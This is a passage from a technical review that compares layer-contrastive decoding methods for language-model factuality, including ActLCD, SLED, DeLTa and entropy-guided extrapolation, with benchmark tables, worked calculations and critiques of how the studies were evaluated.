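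| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 / 41.8 / 29.4 / 43.4 | 91.5 / 92.8 / 90.6 / 93.1 | 74.8 / 73.5 / 74.9 / 77.3 | 82.1 / 81.2 / 82.9 / 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 / 44.7 / 39.8 / 50.5 | 81.3 / 81.6 / 81.0 / 83.0 | 69.7 / 70.6 / 69.9 / 76.5 | 70.4 / 66.2 / 69.0 / 70.8 |

On average, ActLCD beats DoLa by 5.2 points on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on LongFact, 4.8 on StrategyQA and 5.7 on GSM8K. It beats SLED by 15.4, 3.3, 3.9 and 3.5 points, in the same order. Zhang and colleagues tuned SLED's settings on GSM8K, which may have lowered its scores on the other benchmarks. The LongFact results are less certain because they cover only 120 of the 2,280 prompts and ActLCD scores below the plain model on GLM-4.

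On GSM8K, DoLa lowers accuracy for four of the five models. ActLCD scores higher than both DoLa and the plain model in all five cases, even though it can only choose between their two predictions at each token. This could happen if DoLa helps at some tokens and hurts at others.

A further benchmark measures how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Across nine models and two programming languages, ActLCD had the lowest rate of invented packages in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was GLM-4 on JavaScript, where the rate rose from 9.6 per cent with plain decoding to 13.1 per cent with ActLCD. DoLa raised the JavaScript rate on five of the nine models. This is some of the better evidence for ActLCD, because the packages can be checked against a registry without relying on another model's judgement.

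### Does the learned timing cause the gain?

Zhang and colleagues compared ActLCD with DoLa using first the lower and then the upper half of the layers as candidates. ActLCD scored higher both times on all five models, so its lead doesn't come from a better range of candidate layers.

They also replaced the trained policy with a simple rule that contrasts only when the model is confident. On StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4, 64.7 and 66.9 per cent with thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85. All three are below the plain model's 67.8 and the 69.2 that DoLa gets by contrasting at every token. So timing does matter for this model, because the same contrast lowers the score when it is applied only to the wrong tokens.

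But this rule is a weak baseline for the trained policy, because confident predictions are the most likely to be right already. And if confidence means the top token's probability, the contrast can't change anything above about 0.91, where the plausibility constraint usually leaves only one token. At a threshold of 0.85, the rule can therefore have an effect only between 0.85 and about 0.91. The results for Mistral also look suspicious, since all three thresholds give 71.00 per cent, exactly DoLa's score.

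Contrasting only when the model is unsure would be a more natural alternative. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses that trigger without training a policy, although it doesn't contrast layers. When confidence drops below a threshold, it replaces some confidently predicted tokens in the recent text with placeholders, runs the model again, and subtracts the resulting logits. The same trigger would be easy to try with DoLa.

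ActLCD also lacks a baseline that contrasts at the same share of tokens, chosen at random. This would show how much of the gain comes from contrasting less often and how much from choosing the right tokens.

### What training costs

DoLa works on a new model once the user chooses a range of candidate layers, while ActLCD needs logged answers from that model, reference answers, GPT-4o annotations and a trained policy. Because the policy takes the model's hidden states as input, there is no reason to expect it to work on a different model without retraining.

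Training also makes the comparison with DoLa and SLED less fair, because neither learns from token-level labels. The annotation prompts cover TruthfulQA, LongFact, StrategyQA and GSM8K, the same four benchmarks in the results table, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how they kept training questions apart from test questions. This matters most for TruthfulQA, which has no separate training set. If the questions overlap, the policy may have learned where the model goes wrong on those questions. Training on one benchmark and testing on another would rule this out. Comparing ActLCD with other uses of the same labels, such as fine-tuning the model, would also help.

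The extra running time is small by comparison, with ActLCD taking 3 to 5 per cent longer per token than DoLa. But DoLa slowed decoding much more here than it did on the original LLaMA models. It added 33 per cent to the time per token on Llama-3.1-8B and 54 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, which both have large vocabularies. On Mistral, whose vocabulary is about as small as the original LLaMA's, it added 13 per cent. Skipping the contrast doesn't save this time, because the policy uses the early layers' logits to decide whether to contrast.

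### Adjusting the temperature instead

Dynamic Focus Decoding (DFD) also uses early exits to decide which tokens need special treatment, but it doesn't subtract a layer. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, measure the KL divergence between the final layer's distribution and each earlier layer's, then average it over all the layers. In their Llama-3.1-8B example, the average was higher for factual tokens such as "Isaac Newton" than for words like "was". They use it to set the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top tokens and a high one spreads it out. In their default version,

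T = T₀ · (½)^(K/σ)

where K is the average divergence, T₀ sets the base temperature and σ is the increase in K that halves the temperature. The model thus samples more cautiously when its layers disagree and more freely when they agree. Under greedy search DFD has no effect, because temperature never changes which token ranks first.

Luo and colleagues tested it on 500 StrategyQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging three runs. With nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, accuracy was 65.4 per cent for the plain model, 66.7 with DoLa, 68.6 with DFD and 69.2 with both. With locally typical sampling, DoLa did slightly better than DFD, at 69.0 against 68.4, and the combination reached 70.6. DoLa made the answers more repetitive under both sampling methods, while DFD made them more varied.

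DFD's results suggest that the distance between layers helps identify the tokens that need careful decoding, even without contrasting the layers. The early layers supplied most of that signal. With nucleus sampling, DFD scored 67.7 per cent using only the lower half of the layers and 65.8 per cent using only the upper half. Because DFD involves no contrast, it can't show whether the strength of DoLa's contrast matters more than the choice of layer.

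## Using every early layer: Self Logits Evolution Decoding

DoLa and ActLCD subtract one early layer at a time, so their results depend on picking a good one. Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) avoids the choice by using all the early layers. It combines them into an estimate of the correct next-token distribution and then moves the final logits a limited distance towards that estimate. Jianyi Zhang and colleagues published it in 2024 and revised their paper in August 2025. (Hongxiang Zhang, who led the ActLCD study, belongs to a different team.)

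### Training without the answer

Let P_real be the true distribution of the next token. If only one token is right, P_real gives it a probability of 1, and the KL divergence from P_real to the final layer's distribution P_N is simply

KL(P_real ‖ P_N) = −ln P_N(right token)

In the earlier three-token example, the final layer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and B is the correct token. The divergence is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92, and it falls as B's probability rises.

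The gradient tells us how to change the logits. It is the direction in which the divergence grows fastest, so moving the opposite way reduces it. For logits the gradient has a simple form:

P_N − P_real = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.50, −0.60, 0.10)

Moving against it lowers A and C and raises B. Training does much the same thing by adjusting the model's weights instead of its logits, which is possible because the training text contains the correct token. A model answering a question has no such text, so SLED has to replace P_real with an estimate, P_latent.

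The estimate relies on an assumption about the layers. Because training pushes the final layer towards the truth, Zhang and colleagues expect the final logits to be closer to the truth than those of an early layer n. They therefore treat the change from layer n to the final layer as if it were one step of gradient descent:

logits_N ≈ logits_n − step · (P_n − P_real)

Rearranging this gives

logits_n − logits_N ≈ step · (P_n − P_real)

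The only unknowns here are P_real and the step size. SLED searches for the P_real that makes the two sides point in the same direction.

### From one layer to an estimate

SLED tries each plausible token in turn as the right answer. For token i, it takes the one-hot distribution e_i, which gives that token a probability of 1, and computes the cosine similarity between

logits_n − logits_N and P_n − e_i

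Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. SLED sets negative values to zero, squares the rest, and divides each square by the sum of the squares so that the results add up to one.

For the early layer that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the early-minus-final difference is (0.18, −1.39, 1.10), with log-probabilities as logits.

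| Right answer, if it were | P_n − e_i | Cosine | Clipped and squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.40, 0.10, 0.30) | 0.130 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.60, −0.90, 0.30) | 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.98 |
| C | (0.60, 0.10, −0.70) | −0.484 | 0 | 0 |

This layer's estimate is therefore (0.02, 0.98, 0). B gets nearly all of it because B's logit rose the most between the two layers.

To combine layers, SLED adds up the clipped and squared cosines for each token over all early layers and divides by the grand total. A layer counts for more if its change matches one or more candidates well. Then comes a single update of the final logits:

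new logit(i) = old logit(i) − rate · (P_N(i) − P_latent(i))

The *evolution rate* sets the step size. At sampling temperatures other than 1, SLED divides this rate by the temperature. The *evolution scale* is how many of the final layer's top-ranked tokens SLED considers. SLED gives all other tokens a very low logit, which works roughly like DoLa's plausibility constraint, except that the cut-off is a fixed number of tokens rather than a fraction of the top probability.

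With a rate of 1 and the single early layer above, the logits of A, B and C become −1.17, −0.34 and −2.40. After the softmax, B has the highest probability, at 64 per cent, and the divergence from the truth falls from 0.92 to 0.45. Any rate above about 0.21 would have put B first.

Using several layers also protects against a bad one. In the earlier example, layer b was uniform and layer c was useful, with c giving probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. When only these two were available, DoLa's rule picked b and the model still answered A. SLED weights them almost equally and gets (0.36, 0.64, 0). At a rate of 1, the model then answers B.

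SLED compares each early layer separately with the final one. It does not follow the prediction from layer to layer, as the word "evolution" suggests, so shuffling the early layers would give exactly the same result. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) does use the order of the layers, by fitting a straight line to the logits across them.

### The contrast inside the cosine

SLED looks quite different from DoLa, but the cosine contains DoLa's contrast score. If the logits are log-probabilities and the sums cover the whole vocabulary, multiplying out the cosine's numerator gives

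ln(P_N(i) / P_n(i)) + KL(P_n ‖ P_N)

The first term is DoLa's score for token i, and the second is the divergence, which is the same for every token. In the worked example, DoLa's scores are −0.18, 1.39 and −1.10 and the divergence is 0.30, so the numerators are 0.12, 1.69 and −0.80. A token whose probability fell, as A's did, can still get a share of the estimate if its log probability fell by less than the divergence.

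The main difference is that DoLa ranks the plausible tokens by the contrast alone, while SLED uses the contrast only to make a limited correction to the final logits. The calculation below illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. It uses the same probabilities as the earlier example of how DoLa can go wrong, and treats all the remaining tokens as one.

| | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma |
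|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Final layer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| SLED's estimate | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| New logit, rate 1 | **−1.17** | −1.23 | −2.17 |
| New logit, rate 2 | −1.64 | **−1.26** | −1.53 |
| New logit, rate 3 | −2.12 | −1.29 | **−0.88** |

DoLa picks Tacoma. SLED's estimate also favours Tacoma, but the model answers Olympia at any rate between about 1.1 and 2.4, because Olympia started with five times Tacoma's probability. So SLED can get the right answer from a wrong estimate if the rate is right. At a rate of 1, the correction is too weak to displace Seattle, and at 3, the model answers Tacoma.

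### When the final layer is wrong

Jianyi Zhang and colleagues support the gradient assumption by measuring the cosine similarity on text where the right token is known, and they find that it is positive on average. This suggests the assumption holds for the typical token, but SLED has to help on the minority of tokens that the model gets wrong. If 95 of every 100 tokens had a cosine of 0.5 and the five wrongly predicted ones had −0.5, the average would still be 0.45.

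A positive cosine for the right token isn't enough either, because a wrong token can have a higher one. In the table above, Olympia's cosine is 0.49 and Tacoma's is 0.78. A more useful measurement would count how often SLED's estimate ranks the right token above the final layer's first choice when that choice is wrong.

Layer-contrastive methods often treat the final layer as the most reliable, an assumption that Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) criticized in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* before SLED appeared. SLED doesn't assume that the final prediction is correct, but it does assume that the logits change in the right direction between the early layers and the final one, which is nearly as strong an assumption.

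Google's own explanation, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (2025), gives a different impression of SLED. In it, Rashtchian and Juan, two of SLED's developers, describe the method as a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers. Their example is a word problem about six toys that cost 10 tokens each, with 10 per cent off for buying four or more. Without SLED, the model writes "6 x 10 = 60", omitting the discount. Many intermediate layers predict "x" instead of "=" after "6 x 10", and with SLED the model writes "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

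SLED mostly favours tokens that gained probability after the early layers, whereas an average of those layers would favour a token that many of them predict. Here, "x" lost probability to "=". Suppose an early layer gives "=" 0.30, "x" 0.60 and everything else 0.10, and the final layer swaps the probabilities of "=" and "x". SLED's estimate gives "=" 0.96 and "x" 0. At a rate of 1, SLED then raises the probability of the wrong token, "=", from 0.60 to 0.73.

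The example can still work because the cosine also divides by the length of P_n − e_i, which is shorter for tokens that were already probable at the early layer, so those tokens score higher. This effect matters most when KL(P_n ‖ P_N) is large, that is, when the early layer gave a lot of probability to tokens that have almost none at the final layer. Suppose the early layer gives "=" 0.10, "x" 0.50 and everything else 0.40, and the final layer gives them 0.555, 0.4449 and 0.0001. The estimate is now 0.47 for "=" and 0.53 for "x", and at a rate of 2 the model outputs "x".

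Tokens that compete with neither candidate can therefore affect whether SLED follows the early layers or moves further away from them. It is hard to see why those tokens would indicate which candidate is correct. The toy problem's result may be accurate, but the gradient argument doesn't predict it.

SLED's update is also equally strong whether the early layers match a candidate closely or hardly at all. SLED divides the squared cosines by their total, so cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same estimate as 0.8 and 0.4, namely 0.80 and 0.20.

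### What the SLED team reports

The 2024 version covers LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The 2025 revision lists Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight models), with 1 to 45 billion parameters. Both versions include mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Jianyi Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains and say combining SLED with other decoding methods can improve results further.

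Rashtchian and Juan report results for Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral. On two difficult datasets, SLED improved accuracy by up to 16 per cent over both plain decoding and DoLa. They also say that SLED helps both base and instruction-tuned models. The 16 per cent figure is the best case, so it is a poor guide to the gain a user should expect from another model.

For multiple choice, SLED computes the probability of each answer from its adjusted logits and chooses the highest. If it applies a softmax first, as the word "probability" implies, it avoids the worst problem with DoLa's TruthfulQA scores, which came from adding up raw contrasts. But SLED's token cut-off may cause the same trouble as DoLa's constraint, because a ready-made answer receives a large penalty for each token outside the model's top 10 or 20 choices. Comparing SLED with the cut-off alone would show how much of a gain on FACTOR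 or multiple-choice TruthfulQA comes from the early layers.

### A second team's results

The most detailed outside test of SLED is in the ActLCD study. Hongxiang Zhang and colleagues needed SLED as a baseline, but the released code did not work with the newest models. They updated it and contacted the SLED team to get the details right. They also mention "limitations of the previous implementation" without specifying them.

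They checked the new code on LLaMA 2, and it came close to the published scores:

| Published / reproduced | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 61.31 / 60.83 | 15.01 / 15.01 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 64.67 / 64.37 | 21.15 / 20.92 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 66.81 / 66.68 | 29.34 / 28.73 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 69.96 / 69.69 | 36.54 / 36.69 |

The largest gap is 0.61 points, or eight GSM8K problems. So the difficulty was in the software, and SLED's reasoning scores on these models look sound. The check doesn't cover the multiple-choice results or the gain over plain decoding, which would require rerunning the baseline.

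The gains mostly disappear on newer models. This table shows the percentage-point change in each score when using SLED instead of plain greedy decoding. For LongFact, precision is the share of stated facts that are true, and recall is the number of true facts divided by 128.

| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: informative | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
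| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −13.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | −2.2 | −19.7 | +0.2 | −7.6 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 | +1.7 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −1.5 | −2.7 | +0.9 | −1.4 | +0.2 | −1.4 |

Most of the changes are under one point in either direction, and the large ones are losses. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 118 true facts per long answer to 101, with almost no change in precision. The ActLCD paper suggests that SLED favours ending the answer early. That would fit the fall in recall on all five models, although the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

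Whether SLED outperforms DoLa depends on the task. On GSM8K, SLED scores 0.5 to 3.9 points higher for all five models. On open-ended TruthfulQA, DoLa's combined score for truth and informativeness is 4.9 to 13.8 points higher.

SLED also seems to change the output less than DoLa. In the test of how often models invent software packages, SLED changed the error rate by an average of 0.7 points, up or down, across nine models and two programming languages, compared with 3.0 points for DoLa. SLED lowered the rate in nine of the 18 cases, raised it in eight and left one unchanged. Its largest increase was 1.1 points, whereas DoLa added 9.5 points to CodeGemma's error rate on JavaScript. On this evidence SLED is the safer choice, but it did little good on average.

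The changes can be small, as one StrategyQA example shows. The question is whether Josh Blue, a comedian who has cerebral palsy, could take part in the Paralympics. The plain model answers that he is a comedian and that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, so he could not. SLED's answer is the same except that it omits "with disabilities". With DoLa, the model mentions his cerebral palsy but still concludes that he can't compete.

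Flat early exits might explain why Llama-3.1-8B gains so little. If every early layer were exactly uniform, SLED's estimate would rank the tokens in the same order as the final layer, and at rates up to 2 the update could not change which token comes first. *PruneCD* found that the early layers of the instruction-tuned version are close to uniform. The lower recall on LongFact shows that SLED still changed the output, but in a thousand-token answer, a few different token choices can change much of the text that follows.

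These results may not be a fair test of SLED. The ActLCD paper says that for DoLa, SLED and ActLCD, it split the layers into a lower and an upper half and used one of them. If so, this version of SLED didn't use every early layer, which is supposed to be the method's main advantage. A useful next test would be to run SLED with every early layer, particularly on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4.

### Tuning the rate

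SLED doesn't require the user to choose a layer, but a poorly chosen evolution rate can still ruin the result. Hongxiang Zhang and colleagues searched for good values on GSM8K. Each cell gives the accuracy at evolution scales of 10 and 20.

| Model | Plain | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | – | 56.2 / 56.1 | 56.7 / 56.6 | 36.7 / 37.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 60.1 | – | 60.0 / 60.4 | 60.7 / 61.0 | 53.8 / 52.9 |
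| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 53.2 | – | 53.1 / 53.2 | 53.5 / 53.5 | 36.6 / 35.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.1 | – | 82.3 / 82.0 | 82.6 / 82.9 | 81.0 / 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 70.4 | 70.2 / 70.2 | 70.4 / 70.3 | 68.8 / 69.0 | – |

At rates up to 2, changing the scale changes the score by at most 0.4 points. Varying the rate between 1 and 2 also makes little difference, except on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But raising it from 2 to 3 lowers the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral by 17 to 20 points.

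The update formula could explain the sudden drop. Suppose the final layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the early layers give no evidence for either, so the estimate is 0.50 for each. The update then pulls the two logits together, which is reasonable if the evidence is neutral. At a rate of 2 they become −0.76 and −0.80, and the first token is still slightly ahead. At a rate of 3 they become −0.96 and −0.60, which puts the second token ahead even though no layer favoured it.

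A rate of 2 is the highest at which a neutral estimate can never reverse the order of two tokens, whatever their probabilities. At a rate of 3, if two tokens share all the probability, the less likely one overtakes whenever the likelier one has between 50 and about 93 per cent. Math problems have many steps, and one such reversal can make the final answer wrong. Gemma-2-9B lost only 1.5 to 2.7 points, possibly because it gives its top tokens higher probabilities, which would leave fewer tokens in the affected range.

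The rate also determines which predictions SLED can change. At a rate of 1, SLED cannot replace the most likely token once that token has more than about 84 per cent of the probability, even if the estimate puts all of its probability on the runner-up. The limit rises to 98 per cent at a rate of 2 and 99.7 per cent at a rate of 3. DoLa's limit is about 91 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings on the GSM8K test questions themselves, which weakens the evidence for the small gains there. All the scores in their search correspond, after rounding, to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,319, the size of the test set, and for four of the models the best score in the search is also the one in the main results. The gains on those four models are 5 to 11 problems, each the best of six attempts, so luck could account for much of them.

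For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by contrast, the main results list 68.99 per cent on GSM8K, from a rate of 2 and a scale of 20, which the ActLCD paper describes as a loss compared with plain decoding. The search also found 70.43 per cent at a rate of 1 and a scale of 10, one problem better than plain decoding, so the reported loss comes from the chosen setting. Zhang and colleagues say they weighed accuracy against "syntactic correctness", which may be why they passed over the higher score.

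The rate chosen on GSM8K may also be too high for open-ended questions, where several continuations are often reasonable and the most likely one has less of the probability. GLM-4's 20-point fall in informative answers might be an example. Anyone trying SLED should start at a rate of 1, compare it with plain decoding on the kind of questions they care about, and be wary of rates above 2.

### The cost of reading every layer

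Rashtchian and Juan put SLED's decoding time at about 4 per cent above DoLa's, which is surprisingly little given how much more SLED computes. On LLaMA-7B, SLED applies the output matrix to about four times as many early layers as DoLa. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has a larger vocabulary, 31 early exits take roughly 16 billion multiplications, twice as many as the model's own forward pass.

Memory traffic probably explains the small difference in time. When a model generates one text at a time, the processor spends most of each step fetching weights. It can fetch the output matrix once and apply it to all the layers, so the extra multiplications add almost no time. They would add more on a server that answers many users at once, where arithmetic limits the speed.

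The 4 per cent slowdown is also relative to DoLa, which was itself 33 per cent slower than plain decoding on Llama-3.1-8B in the ActLCD measurements. If the same ratio held in the SLED measurements, SLED would take about 39 per cent longer than plain decoding, for a gain of nine GSM8K problems.

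## Changing what is contrasted: extrapolated final layers and pruned models

DoLa, ActLCD and SLED all compare a model's own final layer with its own early exits. The final layer may favour a wrong answer whose lead over the right one is shrinking from layer to layer, so DeLTa replaces that layer's logits with values extrapolated from a trend fitted across layers. An early exit's distribution may be too flat for subtracting it to help, so PruneCD replaces the exit with the output of a pruned, weaker copy of the model.

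### Reading a later layer off a straight line

DeLTa treats a token's logits at successive layers as points on a graph. It fits a straight line through them and uses the line's value at a "virtual" layer as the new logit. In this example, a model has 32 layers and two tokens are competing:

| Token | Layer 28 | Layer 30 | Layer 32 (final) | Layer 33 (virtual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
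| B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.75 |

A ranks highest at the final layer. But B gains 0.55 per layer and A gains only 0.1, so B overtakes A at about layer 32.4 and ranks highest at layer 33.

These points lie exactly on a line, so the same result follows from two layers alone:

new logit = layer 32 + ¼ · (layer 32 − layer 28)

This is the general contrast formula from Wang and colleagues, with a multiple of ¼. Extrapolation is therefore a mild layer contrast that keeps the original logits, which helps it avoid DoLa's mistake with "Tacoma". Suppose the logit of a token C rises from 0 at layer 28 to 3.2 at layer 32, just enough to pass the plausibility threshold. DoLa would choose C if it subtracted layer 28, but the fitted line puts C at only 4.0 at layer 33, which is too low for it to be chosen.

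He and colleagues fit the line to every layer from a chosen starting point to the last one, and keep DoLa's constraint with α at 0.1. They use validation data to choose where the fit starts (one to six layers before the last) and where to read the line (at the final layer or half a layer beyond it).

The next table gives the scores of the plain model, a control called "filter" and DeLTa, with the fitted layers and the reading point in brackets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test short factual answers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and the other two models have 32.

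| Plain / filter / DeLTa | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (open) | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 (26–28, at 28.5) | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 (31–32, at 32.5) | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 (30–32, at 32) |
| TriviaQA | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 (27–28, at 28) | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 (28–32, at 32) | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 (31–32, at 32) |
| Natural Questions | 11.5 / 13.0 / 13.0 (27–28, at 28) | 16.0 / 18.2 / 17.9 (27–32, at 32) | 14.0 / 16.4 / 16.4 (31–32, at 32) |
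| StrategyQA | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 (25–28, at 28) | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 (29–32, at 32) | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 (28–32, at 32) |
| GSM8K | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 (27–28, at 28) | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 (26–32, at 32) | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 (28–32, at 32) |

Validation chose a point beyond the last layer in only two of the 15 cases. In the other 13, DeLTa doesn't extrapolate at all.

### Where DeLTa's gains come from

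The filter control applies the plausibility constraint to the plain model, without any line. It also uses a repetition penalty of 1.2, which the plain model lacks. He and colleagues sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.9, so removing unlikely tokens can help by itself.

Llama-3.1-8B gains 7.3 points on GSM8K with DeLTa, but 5.0 of them appear with the filter alone. The filter also beats DoLa in 10 of the 15 cases, whichever half of the layers DoLa searches. This weakens the case for DoLa, though the result may not carry over to greedy decoding, where the filter has no effect without a contrast.

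In five cases, DeLTa and the filter are the same method. DeLTa fits a line to only the last two layers and reads it at the last one, and because a line fitted to two points passes through both, the result is the ordinary final logits. The scores match exactly in all five cases. With these settings, DeLTa can't draw more knowledge out of Qwen on TriviaQA than filtering does, although He and colleagues suggest that it does.

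Most of what remains is smoothing. When the fit covers layers 28 to 32 and DeLTa reads it at layer 32, least squares gives

new logit = 0.6 · z₃₂ + 0.4 · z₃₁ + 0.2 · z₃₀ − 0.2 · z₂₈

where z is the logit at each layer (layer 29 drops out). Layers 30 and 31 are added, not subtracted. A jump that occurs only at the last layer shrinks to 60 per cent of its size, which is nearly the opposite of what DoLa does. Yet this setting gave Llama-3.1-8B gains of 6.1 points over the filter on StrategyQA and 2.3 on GSM8K. Across the eight cases of real smoothing, DeLTa beat the filter six times.

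The two real extrapolations also beat the filter, by 4.7 and 6.1 points, but Mistral still ended up 6.8 points below the plain model. DeLTa's results are therefore better evidence for averaging the last few layers than for predicting what a deeper model would output. Even the evidence for averaging needs a check with greedy decoding, because smoothing can change the spread of the logits, which under sampling works like a change of temperature.

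He and colleagues justify the straight line by measuring R², the share of a token's variation across layers that the line explains. For the top 50 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, the average R² was below 0.6 when the fit started in the lower layers and about 0.9 when it started near the end. Part of that rise is automatic, because a later start leaves fewer points to fit. Two points always give an R² of 1, and pure noise averages 0.5 with three points and 0.25 with five.

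A later test suggests that linearity is a poor predictor of whether the correction works. In *Route, Don't Fix*, Dong, Wang and Jin (2026) combined a DoLa-style contrast with a DeLTa-style extrapolation. On TruthfulQA, the combination raised accuracy by 11.4 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 10.0 points on an 8-billion-parameter one, but lowered it by 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-14B, even though R² was between 0.53 and 0.55 for all three. On MedQA, a medical multiple-choice test, the correction cut the Qwen model's accuracy to 0.9 per cent.

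Even the Llama gains are uncertain, because Dong and colleagues count an answer as correct if its sentence embedding is close enough to that of a reference answer. A false answer that shares most of its words with the reference could pass. They also used the same layer numbers on models of different depths, which may have contributed to the failure on Qwen.

DeLTa took 1.4 times as long per token as plain decoding on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.6 times as long on Mistral and 5.1 times as long on Llama-3.1-8B. Much of this slowdown looks avoidable. The new logits are a fixed weighted sum over layers, and the output matrix is linear, so a program could sum the rescaled hidden states with those weights first and multiply by the matrix once. The constraint also needs the ordinary final logits, so each token would take two multiplications by the matrix, however many layers the line covers.

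### Entropy-guided extrapolation

Das and colleagues change both sides of the comparison. To choose the early layer, they compute the entropy of each candidate's early-exit distribution. They subtract the candidate with the lowest entropy on TruthfulQA and the one with the highest on FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K. Unlike DoLa's rule, theirs doesn't depend on the final layer, which might be wrong.

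The two rules are motivated by results on 100 prompts from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In LLaMA-7B, predictions for TruthfulQA answers kept changing over the last layers, while those for plain factual questions settled earlier. Das and colleagues infer that TruthfulQA needs a low-entropy layer near the top. Their argument for the highest-entropy rule is weaker. That rule picks the candidate layer with the flattest distribution, and subtracting a uniform distribution does not change the ranking, so the rule tends to choose the layer that changes the ranking least.

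On the other side of the contrast, they extrapolate the final distribution, but only for tokens where the JSD between adjacent layers changes enough at the end of the network. For example, if the JSD is 0.05 between layers 30 and 31 and 0.08 between layers 31 and 32, the relative change is 0.6, and extrapolation starts if that exceeds a tuned threshold. A fall from 0.05 to 0.02 gives the same 0.6, so extrapolation can also start when the prediction is settling down.

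The method then takes the most probable tokens, keeps those whose probability rose or fell steadily over roughly the last ten layers, and fits a line to each token's probabilities. It usually extends the line five layers past the final layer, much further than DeLTa does. Because it fits probabilities rather than logits, the results can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, a token whose probability climbs from 0.1 at layer 23 to 0.8 at layer 32 would reach 1.19 at layer 37. A normalisation step must correct such values before the contrast.

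An ablation on multiple-choice TruthfulQA separates the two changes:

| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Plain model, extrapolated | 26.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| DoLa, extrapolated | 34.3 | 62.8 | 33.6 |
| Lowest entropy | 32.7 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Lowest entropy, extrapolated (full method) | 36.1 | 63.7 | 37.0 |
| Highest entropy, extrapolated | 30.2 | 58.1 | 30.5 |
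| Layer 0, extrapolated | 31.3 | 61.2 | 29.8 |
| Random layer, extrapolated | 29.3 | 56.7 | 27.4 |

Replacing DoLa's rule with lowest entropy does little by itself. MC1 rises by half a point, and the other two measures fall. Extrapolation helps more, but how much depends heavily on the early layer. It adds 6.8 points to MC3 with the lowest-entropy layer and 1.5 with DoLa's. With layer 0 it seems to add nothing, since Chuang and colleagues got 30.1 from layer 0 without it. If extrapolation made the final distribution more accurate, it would probably help with every early layer. Das and colleagues tuned the settings for the full method, which may explain why extrapolation helps most with the lowest-entropy layer.

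The DoLa row is identical to the published scores without the final softmax, so the length problem probably affects the whole table. In the DoLa paper, the best fixed layer also beat the full method on MC2 and MC3.

When the models write their own answers, the gains over DoLa are consistent but small. Across the four LLaMA sizes, the full method adds 1.2 to 2.4 points on open-ended TruthfulQA, 0.3 to 2.2 on StrategyQA and 0.5 to 2.9 on GSM8K. There is no ablation for these tasks, and extrapolation is applied to only 1.6 per cent of LLaMA-7B's tokens on StrategyQA and 5.4 per cent on GSM8K, so the entropy rule could be responsible for part of the gain. Because extrapolation is rare, the method is only 6 to 10 per cent slower than plain decoding. Extrapolating every token nearly doubled the time and lowered accuracy.

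### How flat the early exits are

Changing the final-layer side can't do much if the early exit gives it nothing to work against. *PruneCD* measured this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 TriviaQA prompts:

| | Mean entropy | Top-25 tokens shared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 25 |
| DoLa's early exit | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Pruned model | 2.27 | 15.50 |

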